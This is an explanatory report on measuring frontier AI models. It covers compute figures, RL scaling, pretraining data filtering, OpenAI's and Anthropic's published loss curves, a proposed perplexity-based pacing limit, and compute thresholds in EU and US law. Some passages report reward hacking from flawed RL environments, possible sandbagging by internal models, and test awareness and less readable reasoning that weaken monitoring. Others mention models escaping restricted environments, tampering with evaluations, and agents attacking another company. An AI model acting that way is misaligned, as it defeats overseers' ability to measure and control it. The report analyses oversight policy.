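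Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, scored about the same as Grok 4, although Moonshot had pretrained it with less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. This somewhat overstates the difference in compute, because the Grok 4 figure includes RL and the Kimi figure doesn't. Kimi also had the advantage of coming out four months later. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the compute figures alone that the two models would get similar scores.

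Reasoning models gain much of their advantage by writing long chains of thought before they answer, which takes extra computation every time someone uses them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning (RL) itself by comparing two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. The model's score on a maths competition rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more computation at the time of use, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL training. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL training.

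Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Older studies suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times more compute when the model is used. If RL needs twice as many powers of ten as that, it would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. He argues that the early gains were feasible because companies had started with so little RL, and that this can't continue now that RL uses about as much compute as pretraining at some companies. He reached the figure of 1,000,000 by combining several rough ratios and presents it as an educated guess.

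Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence on RL was thin, because Ord had estimated slopes from a few points in OpenAI's charts, and the original version had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had found a version with relative numbers, which weakens that objection, but he still had detailed curves from only one company. Epoch AI's better argument is that RL methods improve. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

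Epoch AI also pointed out that the extra cost of using reasoning models falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to get the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Such savings come partly from distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The small model's compute figure doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than on other work, so their scores may exaggerate what they can do.

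Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how far RL can improve models, but both views imply that an outsider needs more than the pretraining compute figure to predict a model's abilities. Adding RL compute would help but would still leave out the computation that users pay for, which matters because the same model can do better on a hard problem when it works for longer.

### Removing knowledge before pretraining

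Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in which questions they answer correctly if their developers trained them on different text. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers remove one subject from the data and train a second model from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Training one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. The team wanted the models trained on filtered data to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

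Their filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list that another model had compiled. It cleared documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data. In the strictest version, the team removed the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training, and the team kept those it classified as harmless. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

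The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. When the team tested them on the removed subject by comparing the probabilities of the answers one at a time, the models did no better than chance. They did better than chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model.

The effect was also hard to undo. Even after the team trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, they were far more resistant to relearning the material than models with safeguards added after pretraining. This matters most for downloadable models, since anyone can retrain them. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. None of the defences the team tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

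The team compiled its list of terms from documents from the same project as the test questions, so the filter probably fits this test better than it would fit a real attacker's questions. The models are also small. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, and the experiment doesn't show how many.

Anthropic's results were weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%; guessing would give 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above chance. Scores on the general tests did not drop significantly at the chosen setting, though the maths results were noisy.

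The model had known little about these subjects to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that know a lot. Anthropic also gives the model's size only as "medium", which makes it hard to compare the two studies. The most useful lesson may be that a company's statement that its filter is accurate is poor evidence that the filtering worked. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on synthetic documents, but adding it as a second check on the real data made the filtering worse. Chen and colleagues could tell this only because they trained models with and without it.

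Filters can also remove individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this reduces an unwanted ability just as much, with less harm to the abilities the developer wants to keep.

Some companies have said they filter hazardous text out of their pretraining data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially about biosecurity. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several such statements and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

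A useful disclosure would include the subjects the developer filtered out, the method, the share of documents removed, and test results for models trained with and without the filter. Readers would then know where to expect gaps in the model's knowledge, which they can't learn from a compute figure or a list of websites. The developer could disclose all this without publishing the hazardous text. Readers would still have to test the finished model, because later training can restore the missing knowledge and a search tool can supply it.

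### What a compute figure alone can support

Suppose a company announces that it pretrained a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes nothing else about it.

Outsiders can be highly confident that the model's loss is lower than the same developer would have reached with 10²⁵ FLOP, the same kind of data and the same methods, but they can't give a figure for the loss itself.

The model can probably also recall a lot of facts, though this is less certain. Scores on knowledge tests have followed scale more closely than scores on maths tests, and a run of that size allows for both a large model and a lot of text. But the developer could have removed whole subjects from that text, so this applies only to knowledge in general. Whether the model can recall how to make a particular pathogen can't be inferred from the figure.

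Any claim about the model's maths, coding or ability to complete long tasks deserves little confidence, because these depend heavily on RL and on how long the model can work. A predicted overall score would be hardly more reliable. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking had about the same pretraining compute, but their ECI scores differ by 13 points, which is equivalent to almost a year of progress at the frontier. Someone who also knew the release date and whether the developer had trained the model to reason could narrow the range of likely scores considerably.

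Compute figures also can't be used to rank two models from different developers unless the models are close in age and the gap in compute is very large. GPT-4.5 almost certainly took more compute than GPT-5 but scored 12 points lower.

Observers used to learn more from a small compute figure than from a large one, because a small one seemed to rule out the most advanced abilities. A small figure still makes broad knowledge less likely. But because of distillation, better training methods and perhaps results like Magic's, an observer can no longer assume that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is harmless, and would have to test it.

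## Reading the pretraining loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Loss measures the result of pretraining more directly than compute does, but companies with closed models rarely publish it. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026, for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. The figures show fairly well how each company's base models have changed over time. Readers can't use them to rank the two companies, and they are a poor guide to what the finished models can do.

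### OpenAI's series

OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports log-perplexity, another name for loss, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress in pretraining.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the table uses Pachocki's rounded figures. The others come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report that covers both companies' curves. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) also uses natural logarithms to explain the chart.

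| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |

A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

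These numbers are meaningful only in relation to each other. K2-Horizon's flagship reached a loss of 0.88, which matches GPT-4.5's figure only by coincidence, because the two were measured on different text with different tokenizers.

### The flat years and the fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell for almost three years. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

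This is mostly right, but pretraining can improve while the loss stays flat. A developer that learns to reach the same loss with a smaller model can serve it more cheaply, and the chart would show no change. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether improvements came from better methods or bigger runs.

The chart also contains fewer separate pretraining runs than points. The identical figures for GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI built both on the same base model, so the second point adds no information about pretraining.

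METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measured the change of pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) by fitting two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers less than a year and only a few models, so the multiple could easily change. 机器之心 gives METR's range for it as roughly 4 to 10.

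More compute is unlikely to explain the whole fall in loss. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that it used between 2 and 49 times as much compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is a further 0.115 lower, about four times that gain. If GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4o, four more gains at the same multiple would take 10,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. Even if the multiple was only 2.2, the further fall would take about 25 times GPT-4.5's compute. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research, though he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

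Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out data.

The fall in loss is probably too large to come from a small test set alone. Suppose the set has only 10,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is then 1.5 ÷ √10,000 = 0.015. Neighbouring tokens of code aren't independent, so the real error would be larger, but testing every model on the same text cancels some of it when the models are compared. Under these assumptions, the drop of 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to be chance. The difference of 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3 could be noise.

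A more serious possibility is that the newer models' training data resembles the test set more closely. OpenAI may have trained them on more code, or on code closer in style to its own. OpenAI has also used text from its earlier models as training data. If those models wrote some of the test code, the newer ones would predict it more accurately. Any of these would lower the loss more on this dataset than on other text.

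OpenAI has also tracked this kind of measure for years, and its researchers try to lower it. When a team keeps choosing training recipes by their results on one dataset, its gains there tend to overstate its gains elsewhere. Pachocki could largely settle whether this has happened at OpenAI by publishing the same series on ordinary prose and on code from other companies.

### The tokenizer

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has about twice as many entries, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good.

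Dividing by the length of the text removes the effect:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts the loss to bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the old tokenizer averages 4.0 bytes per token on OpenAI's code and the new one 4.2. A loss of 0.90 with the old tokenizer is then 0.325 bits per byte, which would be a loss of 0.945 with the new one.

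On those assumptions, the step from GPT-4 (0.91) to GPT-4o (0.904) was really an improvement of about 5%, so the published figures understate progress during the flat stretch. A change of tokenizer is much less likely to explain the fall in 2026. To lower the loss from 0.902 to 0.761 without improving the model, OpenAI would have had to make its tokens about 16% shorter, and developers have tended to make them longer.

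### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published the series to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He hasn't proposed a value or a date for the first limit.

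Pachocki bases the proposal on the view that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99, and GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively at 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which. He also expects models at that level to be more aware that they are being tested, which would make existing audits less reliable.

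If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Developers who wanted their first limit to apply before then would have to agree on it very soon.

The measure doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark, where models eventually answer nearly every question. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning (RL) begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has a test for yet. It stays usable if AI systems take over more of the research, because it depends on the model and not on who designed it.

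The historical pattern is weaker evidence than Pachocki suggests. He matched abilities to loss values after seeing what the models could do, and he says nobody could have known the matches in advance. Zvi accepts that the mathematical results came with the lower loss but questions how much of the gain it caused, since post-training and most other things were improving at the same time. So there is no reason to expect a dangerous ability at a loss of 0.70 rather than 0.74 or 0.65. A cautious developer might still want a limit because of that uncertainty, but its value would be largely arbitrary.

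Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test sets and train on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses progress outside pretraining, especially in models that reason before they answer. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

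It is hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be because the lowest possible loss is unknown. The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model removed 18% of the avoidable loss on OpenAI's code if the minimum is 0.60, but only 6% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If he is right, equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

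### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his own company's pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The next table gives Anthropic's figures as 机器之心 reports them. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

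| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
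| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models are better. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI's figures are per token, and if converted to loss per byte they would be about the size of Anthropic's. Anthropic may therefore be reporting loss per byte, but this is a guess.

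The ratio between two slopes on the same chart doesn't depend on the units, so it is a fair way to compare the shapes of the two companies' curves. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then to the internal model of November 2026. Anthropic's rate of progress therefore roughly doubled, while OpenAI's increased by a factor of about seven. Even the doubling may be an exaggeration, because internal models appear on the chart earlier than they would if Anthropic had waited to release them.

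The data on the three internal models are probably the most useful new information for outsiders. They show that in November Anthropic had a model almost seven AECI points ahead of its best public one, a bigger gap than between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses in-house.

### Why a limit could stop the weaker model

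Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. The three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but their AECI scores were 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively.

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for Pachocki. Its loss of 0.876 was lower than o3's, but its AECI score was only 137, 12 points below o3's. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement and o3 would not have.

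Anthropic's table contains a milder example. The internal model of August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. A loss limit of 0.24 would have stopped the internal model and allowed Opus 5.5.

Cotra and Denain's analysis also suggests that a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on the capabilities index, according to 机器之心. Since early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster than before, but the growth in their index scores hasn't sped up as much.

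Pachocki has a reasonable answer to the example of GPT-4.5. His limit is meant to control what a base model could become. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and the training that produced o3 might have made something stronger from GPT-4.5's base. On this view, GPT-4.5's lower loss was a correct warning about potential that OpenAI hadn't yet developed. The AECI figures can't show whether that is true, because they cover only models the companies built.

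Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't suggested that. He had proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, and had also conceded the point about RL in his own post. The remaining disagreement is about whether loss should be the main basis for a limit or one warning sign among several.

### Gaming the measure

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Once a low loss has consequences, a company has a reason to report a higher one, and it would lose almost no revenue by doing so because customers don't pay for pretraining loss.

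机器之心 lists several ways to do it. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, so a company could change how or when it does this. It could add other training objectives, or replace part of next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, which generates text by refining it in steps. It could also let the format of the test text become less like that of the training data. In each case the model could be just as capable after RL.

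Some of this could happen without intent to deceive, because developers have no agreed definition of where pretraining ends. Loss on the training data can also jump when the data mix changes, as it did for K2-Horizon's flagship. A fixed test set would remove that effect, but a company could still choose which checkpoint to test.

Kaplan argues that a score like the AECI is harder to manipulate, because a company that wants a low score has to release a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors are more likely to catch the lie. This is convincing for models on sale, which anyone can test, but less so for internal models. A company could train an internal model to underperform on tests while keeping its abilities available to staff, and auditors would then need much more than the published score.

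### A shift towards reinforcement learning

The last objection is about what developers would do instead. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push them towards smaller base models with very heavy RL, and perhaps lead them to move next-token prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL environments, which are tasks with scoring rules. A mistake in the scoring can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

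As evidence, Kaplan gives results from an automated audit of four models post-trained in the same period. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended).

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim very well, because it doesn't compare models with more and less RL. It suggests that a larger base model is no less safe after similar post-training. A better test would start from one base model, vary the amount of RL, and measure misalignment each time.

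There is evidence on the other side too. OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts all this but expects the monitoring models to get stronger as well. IT之家, another Chinese news site, gives his examples of what such monitors could catch, including models escaping a restricted environment and tampering with evaluations.

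Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and each argues for a measure on which it has good data. A limit on loss alone would probably lead developers to shift effort into RL, as Kaplan predicts. The result would not necessarily be worse than unrestricted pretraining followed by just as much RL, which is what developers may do without a limit.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

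- the ability of finished models, using a score like the AECI;
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee.

He also wants independent evaluators to have access similar to that of staff, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day delay, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has separately said it will postpone the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

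These measures are closer to the risks than loss is, but most are harder to express as a number, and some are harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A delay is easier to understand, although someone would still have to check that the company was keeping to it.

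### Reactions from others

Most outside researchers welcomed the figures, even if they doubted the proposal. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits, and Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally. Tenobrus wasn't sure perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute. Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the research group DAIR.AI, was glad to see Anthropic follow OpenAI but made the same point as Kaplan about RL. According to the news site PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

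Microsoft showed the most support by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The result was 0.819, which Microsoft described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two models use the same tokenizer, which makes this the only direct comparison so far between two companies' models. The comparison is valid only if Microsoft kept the test code out of its training data, which matters more when a company has had access to the test set.

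The releases also weaken the case for keeping loss secret. OpenAI published its figures even though Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Zvi had expected legal restrictions after Anthropic's share offering to delay its figures until at least 14 December, but Anthropic published them on 4 December. Nathan Calvin, another commentator whom Zvi quotes, suspected that the unredacted METR assessment already contained the company's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic withheld figures that it was willing to publish a month later.

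### Making the figures comparable and checkable

Using bits per byte, as Microsoft has suggested, would remove most of the tokenizer problem. Developers would also need to test on the same text. That text should cover several subjects and languages as well as code, because an advantage on one kind of text may not carry over to others. Magic's claimed efficiency advantage over DeepSeek, for instance, varied widely with the kind of text.

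Ideally an independent body would write or commission the text, keep it private and replace it regularly. If a developer could see the text, it might end up in the training data. If the body never replaced it, developers would gradually adapt their recipes to it. Losses on new text would not be comparable with earlier results unless the body also retested some older models on it, so developers would have to keep their old base models.

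Each figure should come with the size of the test set and a margin of error. Developers should also state which checkpoint they tested, whether they had finished reducing the learning rate, and how much preceding text the model could see, since more context usually lowers the loss. Publishing the loss at several checkpoints would make it harder to report only a favorable one. Publishing the training compute would help readers tell whether a lower loss came from better methods or a larger run.

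Even with all of this, outsiders couldn't check the numbers. They seldom have access to the base model, and companies mostly withhold the token probabilities needed to compute a loss. An evaluator inside the company would have to run the test, or at least watch staff run it, and confirm that the model tested was the one the company went on to train and use. As far as outsiders know, none of the published figures has been checked this way, so for now readers have to trust the companies.

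## Using training compute to decide which models are overseen

Legislators in Europe and the United States use training compute to choose which AI models need extra oversight. They set a compute threshold, above which a developer takes on further duties. Compute is a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure before a model exists. It works tolerably well for deciding which developers to examine first, but by the end of 2026 some very capable models were probably below the American thresholds.

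### Why regulators count compute

At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million and takes 100,000 H100 chips a month. Few developers can afford that, so a threshold at this level excludes universities, start-ups and most other companies without anyone having to list them. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP excludes far fewer developers, because a run of that size costs about $16 million and a company with 10,000 chips can finish it in a month.

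Training compute can also be calculated before a large run begins, because the developer has to choose the model's size and the number of training tokens first. The developer can therefore warn a regulator while the model is still training, whereas tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists.

### The rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model is in this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, for instance because of its test results or its number of business users. It can change the threshold without a new law.

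California's SB 53 is more rigid. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and the state can't designate a model as frontier if it doesn't meet that threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Starting in 2027, a state department has to review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

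New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

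The American figure goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 3 came out the following month. It was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

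The rules differ in what they count towards the total.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | 2023 US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) | Count | Count | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, according to the Act's preamble | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Training of an earlier base model | Counts towards the cumulative total | Counts when a developer builds on a preceding model | Not specified |
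| Answering users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over a regulatory threshold. Generating the synthetic text for K2-Horizon's flagship would have taken between 5 and 30% of its pretraining compute, depending on which model wrote it. If a developer trains a model with 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 25% of that to generate the data, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is above California's threshold, but the model stays below it if the state doesn't count the compute used to generate the data.

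### A borderline model

The training compute attributed to Cursor's coding model Composer 2 depends on whether the count includes its Kimi base model. According to an employee, the base took about a quarter of the total compute. If the base took as much as the original Kimi K2, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Cursor's own training makes up about 9 × 10²⁴.

The EU counts the base model's compute, which moves the total from just below the threshold to just above it. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's compute. Cursor used about three times the original's compute, so the duty to notify would fall on Cursor, assuming regulators consider a coding model general-purpose.

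But "about a quarter" is imprecise. If the base's share was 30%, the total drops to 9.9 × 10²⁴ and the presumption no longer applies. The guidelines accept a 30% margin of error in estimates, so two engineers working in good faith could put Composer 2 on different sides of the threshold. If the version of Kimi that Cursor used had more pretraining than the original, the total would be higher.

Composer 2 is easier to classify under California's law, where it is not a frontier model. Its training compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, is about an eighth of the threshold, and no plausible correction would bring it up to that level.

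### How many models will pass 10²⁶

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various thresholds of training compute. It used investment, chip prices and the length of training runs to estimate the compute of the largest run in each future year. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be spread below that of the largest much as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold.

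| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These counts cover notable models with separate training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base, count as one. A regulator who treated every post-trained version as a new model would have more models to oversee. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to oversee a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

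By December 2026, outsiders could name only a few models that had probably passed 10²⁶, including Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That looks more like the conservative scenario than the median one, but Google and others publish too little for outsiders to make a proper count.

### Anthropic's statement

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for safe scaling, said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Claude takes to train. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports him saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan said the same in his post on pretraining loss and added that many of the models had used considerably less.

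People soon repeated the claim in a stronger form. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, wrote that Anthropic's *frontier* models mostly stay under 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out in reply that McCandlish had spoken of "Most of the Claude models we released this year". That phrase includes small and mid-sized models, so the largest could all be above 10²⁶. A model that advanced the frontier could be an Opus released early in the year rather than one of the bigger Mythos or Fable models.

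The figure includes post-training and RL, according to a later clarification on Twitter that backslashN cites. A pretraining figure alone would have been little use for judging models trained with a lot of RL. Anthropic apparently hasn't said whether it also counted the compute for synthetic data, or for larger models whose outputs it used to train smaller ones, and nobody outside the company can check the number.

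Outside estimates for the largest models are far higher. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated from Anthropic's total compute that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. His guess and McCandlish's statement could both be right if the Mythos and Fable models are a minority of the year's releases.

The statement did change at least one estimate of the training compute for the smaller Opus models. Nesov had guessed that Opus 4 and its updates had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's central estimate for the original Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, may also have been too high, though its range went down to 5 × 10²⁵.

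Anthropic had given a similar hint in early 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the prices used above, $30 million would pay for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the EU's threshold and far below California's. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but a model trained with four times that compute would still have been under 10²⁶ FLOP.

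McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models. He said that because of this threshold, the rules didn't cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 didn't apply. A lower threshold might not have changed that, because the law's definition of a reportable incident depends largely on deaths, injuries or a markedly higher risk of catastrophe.

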